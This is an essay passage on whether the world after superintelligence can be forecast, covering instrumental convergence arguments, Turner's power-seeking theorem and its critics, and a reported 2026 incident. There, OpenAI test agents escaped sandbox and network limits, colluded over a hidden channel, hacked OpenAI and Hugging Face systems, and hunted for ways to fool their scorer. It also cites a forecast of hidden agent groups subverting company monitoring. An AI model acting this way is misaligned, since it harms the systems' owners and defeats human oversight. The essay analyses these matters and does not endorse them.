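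It's a good test, and some economics passes it. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that shoppers who choose at random still buy less of something when its price goes up. Someone who splits 100 dollars at random between pears and one-dollar apples buys 50 apples on average. If apples go up to two dollars, the average falls to 25. Becker's result depends only on the shopper having a budget, not on human psychology or intelligence, and the physical limits on energy and matter give every superintelligence a budget. Yudkowsky's question about limited resources therefore has an answer, although his other two don't.

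Competition can also make outcomes more predictable. Suppose two superintelligences start with equal resources, and one reinvests enough to double its holdings every year while the other's holdings grow by half. After twenty years the first has about 315 times as much as the second, or 99.7 percent of the total. A forecaster who knew nothing about either one's aims could still predict that most resources would end up with agents that reinvest heavily. In 1998 Hal Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning about selection might be among the simple conclusions people could draw about posthumans, much as insects get a few things right about us.

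All this assumes that the competition continues. If one agent wins early, or if the competitors agree to stop and can enforce the agreement, nothing eliminates an agent that spends its resources on something useless. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing agents. He called a single decision-maker with the final say a *singleton* (Porter's coin supported that thesis). A forecast about a singleton has to be based on its values, which makes the track hypothesis relevant.

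### Do the makers' values fix the outcome?

Bostrom reasoned that people would create the superintelligence, or become it, and so could influence what it wanted. Its technology would then let it reshape the world to match. For each set of values that influential people might plausibly hold at the time, there is a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what people with those values want. Bostrom called such a state an *attractor*, and he expected history to settle into one of a fairly small number of them. To predict the far future, one would need to work out who would build the superintelligence and what they cared about.

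Bostrom admitted that this might not yield much detail. Even someone who knew that the universe would end up as pleasant as possible might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter that meant. The first step of his argument has a more serious gap. He allowed that the machine might get unintended values, but set this aside as an exception caused by a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn matter into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

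Machine learning has made it much easier to imagine an AI with goals that nobody intended. Engineers don't write a modern system's goals into it. They reward behaviour during training and hope that the system ends up with the goals they intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives examples of this going wrong. Trainers rewarded one simulated agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned the goal of collecting keys, so where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. The reward was wrong in the tomato case, but in the key case the reward was fine and the agent still learned a goal that only happened to coincide with it.

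The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such failures will shrink as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. He may be right, but the track hypothesis requires more than that, because in Bostrom's picture the machine pushes the world all the way to the extreme its values favour. A small error in those values could then lead to a very different extreme.

Bostrom also assumed that the machine would keep its values. The usual argument is that an agent judges any change to its goals by its current goals, and a version of itself with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to a goal it has, because before the change it hasn't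 failed at anything, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

That seems a fair point about what counts as irrational, but it matters less for the forecast. A machine that chooses its actions by how well the resulting future would score on its present goals will avoid changing those goals, whether or not changing them would be irrational. The forecast depends on whether future systems will work like that, which nobody knows.

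If a superintelligence's makers can't reliably choose its values, we can't predict the end state from knowing the makers. In the example of the friend who drives you to the airport, you knew the destination but couldn't predict the turns. Here nobody knows the destination, but *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that we can still predict something about the route. Very different final goals require some of the same intermediate steps, just as nearly all drivers have to stop for fuel wherever they are going. Yudkowsky, who said in 1998 that none of the old regularities would survive, now thinks a superintelligence's intermediate goals are somewhat more predictable than its final ones.

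### Why different goals might lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he wrote, the robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while switched off and more computing power helps it win more of them. The same reasoning applies to robots with other goals, such as proving theorems or selling shoes.

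In 2012 Bostrom generalized this. He argued that some intermediate goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. His 1998 comment gave no reason for the expansion forecast, but this thesis does, since a galaxy's worth of matter would help with almost any goal.

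In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. Their model has a finite number of states. The agent moves between them, and each state gives it a fixed reward every time it is there. Later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, where γ is between 0 and 1. The *power* of a state s is roughly how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to care about:

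Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best possible plan starting at s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

For example, suppose an agent can move to Off, where it stays forever, or to On. From On it moves to A, B or C, and stays there forever. The rewards for Off, A, B and C are the numbers 1 to 4, in any of 24 possible orders. Suppose also that γ is very close to 1, so the single step spent in On hardly matters.

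| First move | Possible final states | Orders in which this move is best | Power after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 6 of 24 | 2.5 |
| On | A, B, C | 18 of 24 | 3.75 |

Off is the best final state in a quarter of the orders, and in the rest an agent that maximizes reward should avoid it. On has higher power because the agent can then choose the best of three rewards, which is 4 in three-quarters of the orders and 3 in the others.

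The theorem generalizes this. Suppose the states an agent can reach through one move include a relabelled copy of those it can reach through another, and it can't reach either set any other way. Then, for any initial assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards favour the move with more options as favour the other. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most reshufflings favour staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care about the distant future would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

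### What the theorem leaves out

The result holds for an agent that knows its environment completely and always follows the best plan. It also counts the ways the agent's rewards could be reshuffled. The agent avoids being switched off in 18 of the 24 arrangements, but this doesn't mean that a trained agent has a 75 percent chance of doing so. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so its behaviour under shuffled rewards is no guide to what it will do. Similarly, most ways of shuffling the letters on this page would produce gibberish, but that doesn't make the next page likely to be gibberish. Turner has since written that he sometimes imagines retracting the paper, because readers mistook a result about perfect planners for a forecast about trained systems.

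Thorstad also shows how much the argument depends on how one divides the world into states. He replaces Off with Dreamland, a large set of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. In the small tree, six separate sheep-counting states would bring the total to nine final states, and the best one would lie in Dreamland two-thirds of the time. If we trust the counting, we should conclude that most agents would choose to count sheep forever, so the danger would be easy to remove. One could reply that the six states are really all the same, but that means giving up counting states as a guide to what agents want, which the argument about shutdown relied on.

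The best answer to Dreamland is probably that real goals are mostly about the world outside the machine. To an agent that wants paperclips, six kinds of sheep-counting are equally useless, while steel and electricity make a great difference. With this answer, the argument holds for goals of that sort, but it relies on a claim about which goals machines will have, and the thesis was supposed to work without one.

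*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, asks what follows if an agent's desires really are random. Gallow found a bias towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom had supposed, and another towards choices that leave more options open later, which the tree shows. He also found a bias towards leaving less to chance. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and the rewards are again 1 to 4 in random order. The coin toss is strictly best in only one case in six, when C and D have the two highest rewards, and it ties for best in another one in six. A toss averages a good reward with a worse one, so it seldom beats the better of the two certain options.

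These biases can favor different choices. Seizing power over people would open up many options, but the attempt might fail, and conflict leaves much to chance. In his replies to critics, Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. Following Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

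One objection to Gallow is that he compares particular choices when he should compare kinds of plan. In the small tree, each of the four final states is best in 6 of the 24 orders, so no complete plan has an advantage over another. But three of the four plans begin by staying on, and convergence only ever meant this shared beginning. Gallow concedes this for simple trees in his finding about later options. Others object that machines' desires won't be random, and Gallow answers that they should then say what distribution they have in mind. The real disagreement seems to be about how likely different goals are. A forecast about "most goals" needs a measure of this, and neither side can supply one for machines that don't exist yet.

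In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin finds a gap at an even earlier point. The argument assumes that resources "promote" a wide range of goals, and Sharadin thinks it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. If it means making success more likely, one has to specify the alternative being compared. A second telescope helps an astronomer who would otherwise have only one, but not an astronomer who would otherwise have borrowed a better one.

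### How much power would be enough?

Even if the critics are wrong and most superintelligences would want resources, it wouldn't follow that they would take everything. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many agents will therefore seek it. The strongest is that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control of its future. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about states, which seek power but need not obliterate all their rivals, since they may care at least modestly about the people who live there.

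The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could leave us our sunlight and still have almost all of the Sun's energy for its other projects. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a man with $170 billion could just as easily give you $77, about the same fraction of his wealth, but you shouldn't expect him to. Even a tiny sacrifice requires some wish to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the danger as indifference rather than malice, and an entirely indifferent machine would take Earth's sunlight too.

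So the strongest claim depends on whether such a machine would care about people a little or not at all. The theorem can't settle this, because it doesn't cover how training shapes goals. Thorstad is hopeful because today's language models understand morality rather well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. In July 2026, the month after his paper, OpenAI's agents provided some evidence about how far a model's moral understanding governs what it does.

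### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent, a running copy of a model that can act on a computer, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, running with reduced safeguards.

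OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its premises for six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

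Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other people's machines in pursuit of a narrow task, is a fairly good description of the attack, and he wrote it eighteen years earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post written before the investigators' report, called the attack a textbook case and argued that nothing in it was conceptually new. The post traces the prediction through the thought experiment of a machine that converts the world into paperclips and through *AI 2027*, a scenario which argued that training agents to succeed at tasks would make them pursue success itself. It also lists reasons not to be too impressed, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. Omohundro correctly predicted the kind of thing that would happen, but he gave no date or probability, so nobody can calculate how many bits his forecast was worth.

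The details are harder to predict. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she got wrong beforehand. She had expected a handful of agents. She had also thought that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, an assumption made in the Astral Codex Ten post too. But they already had a way to get the answers, which they had found within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026). They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool it.

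The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so days of break-ins could not have improved their results. An observer who assumed that the agents wanted a high score and pursued it optimally, as in Turner's theorem, would have predicted that they would hand in their answers and stop. To predict the break-ins, the observer would also have had to know about the agents' mistake.

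The agents' treatment of one another fits the theory even less well. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, calls their communication and selflessness the scariest part of the incident. Cotra describes agents that volunteered for experiments which might make them fail their own tasks, and several of these ended their runs early. Self-preservation comes first on Bostrom's list, and an economist would expect agents with separate tasks to let others take the risks. The theory can still fit if the whole group counts as the agent, since a group may well sacrifice a member to reach its goal. Some people had expected groups to matter, and *AI 2027* treats the copies of its misaligned AI as a collective. But Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are about single agents, and they don't tell a forecaster when a group will act as one. Forecasters therefore have a practical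 reason to ask Yudkowsky's old question of whether there would be more than one distinguishable agent.

OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and went after access, credentials and information that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". That is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But the agents may instead have been repeating what had earned rewards before, without working out what would be useful for their goals. During a training run that contributed to the main model, both complicated cheating and unauthorized communication became more common, and OpenAI says that the training reinforced the cheating. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. An effect that large counts against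 any version of the thesis in which nearly every capable agent behaves this way regardless of its circumstances.

The evidence on moral understanding is mixed. Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to join. One tried to stop a transfer of private data. Another recognized that it should not harm real systems unrelated to its task, and paused. When a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, it treated this as authorization and continued. Some of these agents therefore behaved like Thorstad's chatbot, which refused, but its answer to a hypothetical question would not have predicted well what the others did. Nothing the agents did came close to the permanent loss of human control in Thorstad's strongest claim, and they were far from superintelligent.

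Even people close to the attack were not good at predicting it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the alarm that led to the discovery went off only on 19 July. Most of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, had stopped a week earlier. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that they fell silent simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and nobody knows why they did.

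Cotra has since forecast that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company against the company's wishes. She writes that the group could then bring in newer and more capable models and compromise the company's security and monitoring, which would help it keep operating.

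## Is this future harder to foresee than any other?

Some of Vinge's critics accept that the world after superintelligence is hard to foresee but deny that this makes it special, because the distant future is hard to foresee even without superhuman machines. Hardly anyone in 1960 could have described social media. Cotra's forecast about hidden groups of agents reaches only six months ahead, and few people would attempt anything so detailed about 2060.

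### Fog and walls

In his 1998 comment, Hanson wrote that he saw no sharp horizon blocking the view, just vision fading into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", which new kinds of mind might thicken somewhat. On the Extropians list that July, he had argued more precisely that predicting date B from date A gets harder as the gap between them grows, whatever the two dates are. He thought the person he was answering had made a much stronger claim about one special date.

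The two views differ on what forecasters gain by waiting. Suppose people can usually see thirty years ahead. If only the number of years ahead matters, forecasters in 2000 can see as far as 2030, and those in 2020 as far as 2050. If there is a wall in 2035, forecasters in 2020 can see only fifteen years ahead, and those in 2034 only one.

In another post, Hanson compared himself with an ancestor in 1898. Both try to forecast facts about the ancestor's descendants in 2098, such as how many there will be and how long they will live. Hanson expected to do better even if his estimates were vaguer, provided they were vaguer because he knew of more possibilities. For example, the ancestor might give one chance in a million to a median age at death above 200, while Hanson gives it one in ten. Hanson would then beat the ancestor by about 17 bits if it happens and lose by only 0.15 bits if it doesn't.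 A believer in the wall would have to say that people learned nothing relevant to 2098 from the whole twentieth century, including from computers.

Naam's "event fog" was a similar idea, and Yudkowsky dismissed it, saying that a superintelligence would soon be "twenty trillion lightyears into the cloud". He has a point, because enough fog blocks the view almost as well as a wall. If half the light gets through every hundred metres, about a thousandth gets through one kilometre and about a billionth gets through three kilometres.

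But some things about the future are much easier to predict than others, whereas fog dims everything behind it. We can predict that faster-than-light signals will be impossible in the year 3000 as confidently as we can for next year. Yudkowsky's answer also leaves out the period before the distant future. The world has to pass through that period first, and the people living then may care most about it.

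The computer scientist Nick Szabo questioned in a blog post whether an unpredictable future was anything new. If the singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. A reader replied that people can predict a good deal about both. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and climate experts' estimates of warming range only from nearly nothing to five degrees.

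The market is an odd example for Szabo's purpose, because traders' intelligence makes it unpredictable. If traders could tell that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise today instead. Cleverer traders therefore make tomorrow's price movements harder to predict. Yet the same traders make other things very easy to predict, such as that gold will cost nearly the same in London as in New York. So adding intelligence to a system can make some of its features harder to predict and others easier.

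A better objection came up in the discussion under Szabo's post. Few people in the early 1950s imagined life after the sexual revolution, and few in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read. Those changes were "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable". People didn't know that their foresight was about to fail, or on what subject. Anyone who announces a wall in 2035 is making a fairly ambitious forecast, because they claim to know both in advance.

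### Limits that apply to everyone

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the parts of any future that depend on new discoveries. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. This resembles the argument about Deep Blue's moves, but it doesn't assume a superior mind. Popper applied it to calculating machines too, since no predictor can obtain its own future results in advance.

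The argument applies to the content of a discovery, but not always to its date or use. In 1990, the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to read human DNA within fifteen years. They finished in thirteen, although none of them could have written down the sequence beforehand. They had a fair idea of how much work remained, which is unusual. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares deep problems to peaks in fog. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but until then even the best of them could say nothing very useful about how far away a proof was.

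Popper's limit is therefore old, though superintelligence could make it matter more. In a second post from 1997, Naam observed that technology often advances much faster than theory until it nears the edge of what existing theories cover, then slows until somebody finds a new theory. During the fast period, an outsider who knows the current theories can roughly predict what is coming. If a superintelligence produced new theories every month, outsiders would have few such periods.

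Forecasters face another limit even when they know every relevant law. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement is off by δ at the start, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt), where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, so the forecast horizon is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend a forecast very little. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only (ln 1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and the gain is about twenty days. The gain for real weather is smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

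*The Structure of Opacity* (2025) describes an ideal billiard table on which each collision multiplies any error in the angle by ten. Someone who knew the first angle to one part in 10¹⁰⁰ would lose track of the balls after about a hundred collisions. Knowing it a thousand times more precisely would add three more collisions. The essay also cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, in which the gravity of people standing near the table would make ideal balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

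A superintelligence would face the same problem, so chaos doesn't make its world harder to predict than ours. Some things remain predictable in both worlds despite chaos. For example, we can't predict which molecule of a gas will hit a given patch of glass at noon, but we can calculate the pressure on the glass. It is also unclear how far the formula applies to history, because nobody has measured λ for a civilization, and a single number probably wouldn't describe one.

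The argument from chaos also applies only if nothing corrects the errors as they grow, as a thermostat would. If a superintelligence steered events towards a goal, many small accidents that now change history would stop mattering, and its values would matter more.

### When change speeds up

These limits would hold even if history kept its present pace. Suppose a forecaster can see about ten years ahead at that pace. If change runs ten times faster, the same skill covers one year. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagines doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. At the faster of those rates, the forecaster would see about a month ahead.

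Steady acceleration limits forecasts much as chaos does. If the pace of change doubles every year, ten ordinary years of change fit into the next three calendar years. A forecaster who could see ten ordinary years ahead would then see only three calendar years ahead, and one ten times as good would see only about six. Hanson's rule can still hold if the gap between two dates is measured by how much changes between them. But people plan in calendar years, so someone who signs a thirty-year mortgage would have to plan for far more change than their parents did.

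The ratio applies only to things that speed up. Altman expects people in the 2030s still to love their families and swim in lakes, and pregnancy will presumably still take nine months. Inventions may also spread more slowly than laboratories produce them. In one post, Finney suggested that ideas might emerge much faster than society could adopt them, with some people pushing ahead while others hung back. He called this "social shear". Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this, because there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. If Hanson is right, it is easier to forecast how people will live in ten years than what laboratories will know.

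### A horizon that moves

But forecasters may speed up too. On 16 September 1998, Michael Lorrey told the Extropians list that a singularity is only the limit of what someone can imagine at a given time. He argued that people see further ahead as they become more intelligent, so the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future". He thought the list's own internet culture was already past the singularity for some people alive in 1998. He expected societies to divide into groups that could not understand one another, according to how many software versions behind they were.

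An earlier post to the list argued that if "singularity" means the date after which prediction becomes meaningless, then that date depends on who is predicting and when, so "the horizon" would be a better name. In his 1998 comment, Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon" for similar reasons. The name implies an observer and allows for many points of entry.

Lorrey is right that such a limit depends on the observer, but that doesn't mean it always recedes. The number of years ahead anyone can see is the amount of change they can foresee divided by the pace of change. If the pace doubles, that number halves unless the forecaster can also foresee twice as much change. Lorrey's argument therefore applies only to people who improve as fast as the world does. It doesn't help anyone in 1998, or now, foresee what those later people will see, because nobody can use their intelligence in advance.

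Vinge answered on 19 September, in the post where he granted that an enhanced person would see a moving horizon. He liked that "horizon" implies continuing change, but he preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggested to him a change like earlier technical ones, which people could absorb because the human mind is flexible. He expected a greater change this time. He also thought "horizon" implied that the same traveller keeps walking, which he had questioned with his comparison to an embryo.

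Only the first of these reasons concerns prediction, and it is about how hard this future is to predict. The second is about who would be there to see it. An observer might forecast quite accurately how much computing power their enhanced successor would own, and still have no good answer to whether they and that successor would be the same person.

### Growth that becomes infinite

A mathematician who hears "singularity" expects something to become infinite. Kremer's model of population does so, and Yudkowsky had proposed a similar story about computers, which Hanson quoted during the 1998 debate. Human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are computers themselves, the first doubling still takes two years, but the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the speed becomes infinite after four years. This is Kremer's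 equation again, with the speed x in place of the population:

dx/dt = ax².

Ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = ax, never does this. It doubles at regular intervals and has a finite value on every date.

Hanson objected that people who worked on computer hardware had never behaved as the equation described. He didn't think anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if their number doubled next year. Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he couldn't see why this would make growth explosive when it had so far been exponential. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the story to illustrate positive feedback, and that it did not describe a plausible situation.

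Gregory Benford, a physicist who also writes science fiction, had a more general objection in 1998. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning something that holds growth back more and more as it proceeds. For example:

dx/dt = ax² − bx³.

While x is small, the new term hardly matters. Growth is fastest when x reaches two-thirds of a/b. At a/b the two terms cancel and growth stops, so x stays finite however small b is.

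This settles the mathematics, but the levelling off may still be abrupt. On Yudkowsky's figures, the speed would become infinite after four years if there were no resistance. If the ceiling is ten times the starting speed, the climb from half the ceiling to 99 percent of it takes a little over two years, but if the ceiling is a thousand times the starting speed, the same climb takes eight days.

With such growth, a small error in the estimate can also cause a large error in the forecast. Suppose the true value of a is 10 percent higher than a forecaster's estimate. The forecaster expects computer speed to become infinite after four years, but it does so after about three years and eight months. At that point, the forecaster expects computers to be eleven times as fast as at the start. With resistance the true figure would be finite, but if the ceiling is high it could still be many times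 larger than eleven, even though the forecaster has the right equation and a date wrong by only four months.

The obstacles Benford had in mind were breakdowns, power failures and the envy of everyone left behind. He expected any small group that advanced beyond view to need protection from an outraged majority. Nielsen replied that a superintelligence might get round these obstacles, or that they might only delay it. But he took from Benford the point that change can happen on different timescales for an individual and a large group, and that each needs its own argument. Vinge doubted that the small group would depend on the majority for long, because he expected it to have its own infrastructure soon.

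More's "Surge" depends on a resistance to rapid change that would exist even without a breakdown or a mob. He doubted that human-level machines would rapidly build superhuman ones, since human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed it. Thinking faster would help only so much without better ideas about what intelligence is. Even if a superintelligence did appear suddenly, More expected its effects to spread gradually, through organizations that work at their own speed. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible, because they first had to reorganize their work. He thought the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. In the equation, More expected a large b. Vinge thought a slow transition would be much safer and hoped for one, though he didn't expect it.

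### The wrong part of a black hole

Vinge told the commentators that the greatest weakness of the name "singularity" was probably that it suggests something infinite. He had borrowed the term from general relativity to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, criticizes talk of technological singularities on almost the same grounds. He recalls that an early model of the atom had electrons circling the nucleus like planets. By the physics of the day, they should have crashed into it in far less than a second. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong and, over a few decades, replaced it with quantum mechanics.

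Hut and Vinge could agree that a singularity marks the failure of a model, but they would disagree about what comes next. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes characters in Vinge's fiction who say that new models must take over at the singularity and that "those new models are beyond our intelligence". Physicists learned quantum mechanics, and if people could also learn the models that fit a superhuman world, the singularity would be one more hard problem. Vinge's case that it is special depends on people being unable to learn those models, which is again the claim about strong superhumanity.

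Stewart Brand, who writes about technology and long-term thinking, then moves the unknowable part to the *event horizon*, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing inside can escape. Many people do the same, but known physics still works there. According to general relativity, a traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual. Inside the one at the centre of our galaxy, which has about four million times the mass of the Sun, the traveller would by the same theory have at most about a minute left. Since 2012 some physicists have argued that quantum effects would burn up the traveller at the horizon, but this remains disputed. General relativity fails close to the singularity at the centre, where it gives an infinite density.

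An event horizon adds nothing to the usual difficulty of forecasting. It stops signals from getting out, so people outside can never check their calculations by looking, but no one can observe the future in advance either. Forecasters have always had to rely on theories that they expect to hold where they can't look. Vinge's 1983 article made a better comparison, to the centre of a black hole, where known physics breaks down.

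Altman opened his 2025 essay with the claim that "we are past the event horizon". Fortune (2025) took this to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman was more cautious, calling present methods a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguishing them from an AI that rewrites its code without help. A horizon is a reasonable image for a point of no return, and Bostrom used it this way in 2026, in remarks repeated in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Someone falling into a black hole notices no change when crossing the horizon, and he thought people might likewise be unable to tell when they had entered the singularity.

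The rest of Altman's essay describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way from every point, so no date on it is special. He writes that most of the path ahead is now lit and that the dark areas are receding, which is close to the opposite of Vinge's view. He does find it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but this is ordinary uncertainty about future discoveries, which Popper would have expected.

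By the summer of 2026, several executives were using "singularity" in their own ways. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in May placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", and Elon Musk and Altman, who both said in July that we were already in it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes an industry analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed. Jackson wanted to see an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, and he didn't think the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done either. Altman and Jackson disagreed about what AI can do now, and neither claimed that the future had become unknowable. Altman could hardly have claimed that consistently, since his essay had forecast systems capable of novel insights for 2026 and robots doing tasks in the real world for 2027.

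## How well have forecasts about AI held up?

Altman's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are among many predictions about AI that name a date, and many of the older ones can now be checked. They are only indirect evidence about Vinge's wall, which he placed at the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Most people don't think that has happened, despite what Musk and Altman said in July. So every forecast that can be checked is about the world before the wall, and forecasters could get all of them right and still know nothing about what comes after it.

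The record of past forecasts can still help answer two smaller questions. The first is whether forecasts about AI are more accurate than giving every outcome equal odds. This matters because people who can't predict next year's machines are unlikely to do better with later ones. The second is whether forecasters become less able to predict far ahead as AI improves, as we would expect if a wall is close.

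### Vinge's own predictions

Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and 2030 hasn't passed yet. He also said more plainly that it would arrive within thirty years. That deadline passed in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which could pass a bar exam but made mistakes when multiplying long numbers. Few people called it superhuman.

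Vinge expected developing the software to involve many false starts, so he thought machines would become self-aware only after their hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. This fits events so far. Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations a second in one book and 10¹⁴ in a later article, and a single AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about 10¹⁵.

One of Vinge's warning signs would have misled people. He wrote that if there was to be no singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, at three or four billion cycles a second, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, so total computing power per chip kept growing. Just before researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips, someone who watched only clock speeds would have concluded that there would be no singularity.

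Vinge's best prediction comes from his reply to the 1998 comments. If programmers kept specifying exactly what very large systems should do, he would bet on one failed project after another. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the singularity was likely, and he guessed that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Fourteen years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network. Given five guesses per picture, it got 15 percent of the pictures wrong, compared with 26 percent for the next-best entry. Nobody wrote rules telling the network how to recognize objects. It started with random values for its 60 million adjustable numbers, and training gradually changed them to improve its answers. Companies train today's language models in much the same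 way on a vastly larger scale, and the models usually choose each word partly by chance.

That prediction came true on time. It deserves only partial credit, because neural networks were already reading cheques for American banks in 1998 and Vinge was picking a method that existed. He also meant it as a sign that the singularity was approaching, and nobody yet knows whether it is one.

Vinge has so far been wrong about the route to superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier route than pure AI. He suggested, among other things, letting teams of a person and a computer play in chess tournaments. Kasparov played the first such match in 1998, and for some years good teams could beat computers playing alone, but today a human partner adds almost nothing. In AI research, however, people and machines together still do better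 than machines alone. Vinge also thought it impractical to confine a superhuman machine, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 were not superhuman.

### The length of task that a machine can finish

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The models failed more often on the tasks that took people longer, roughly according to this curve:

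p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *50 percent time horizon*, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though METR noted that the doubling time might have been closer to four months since 2024.

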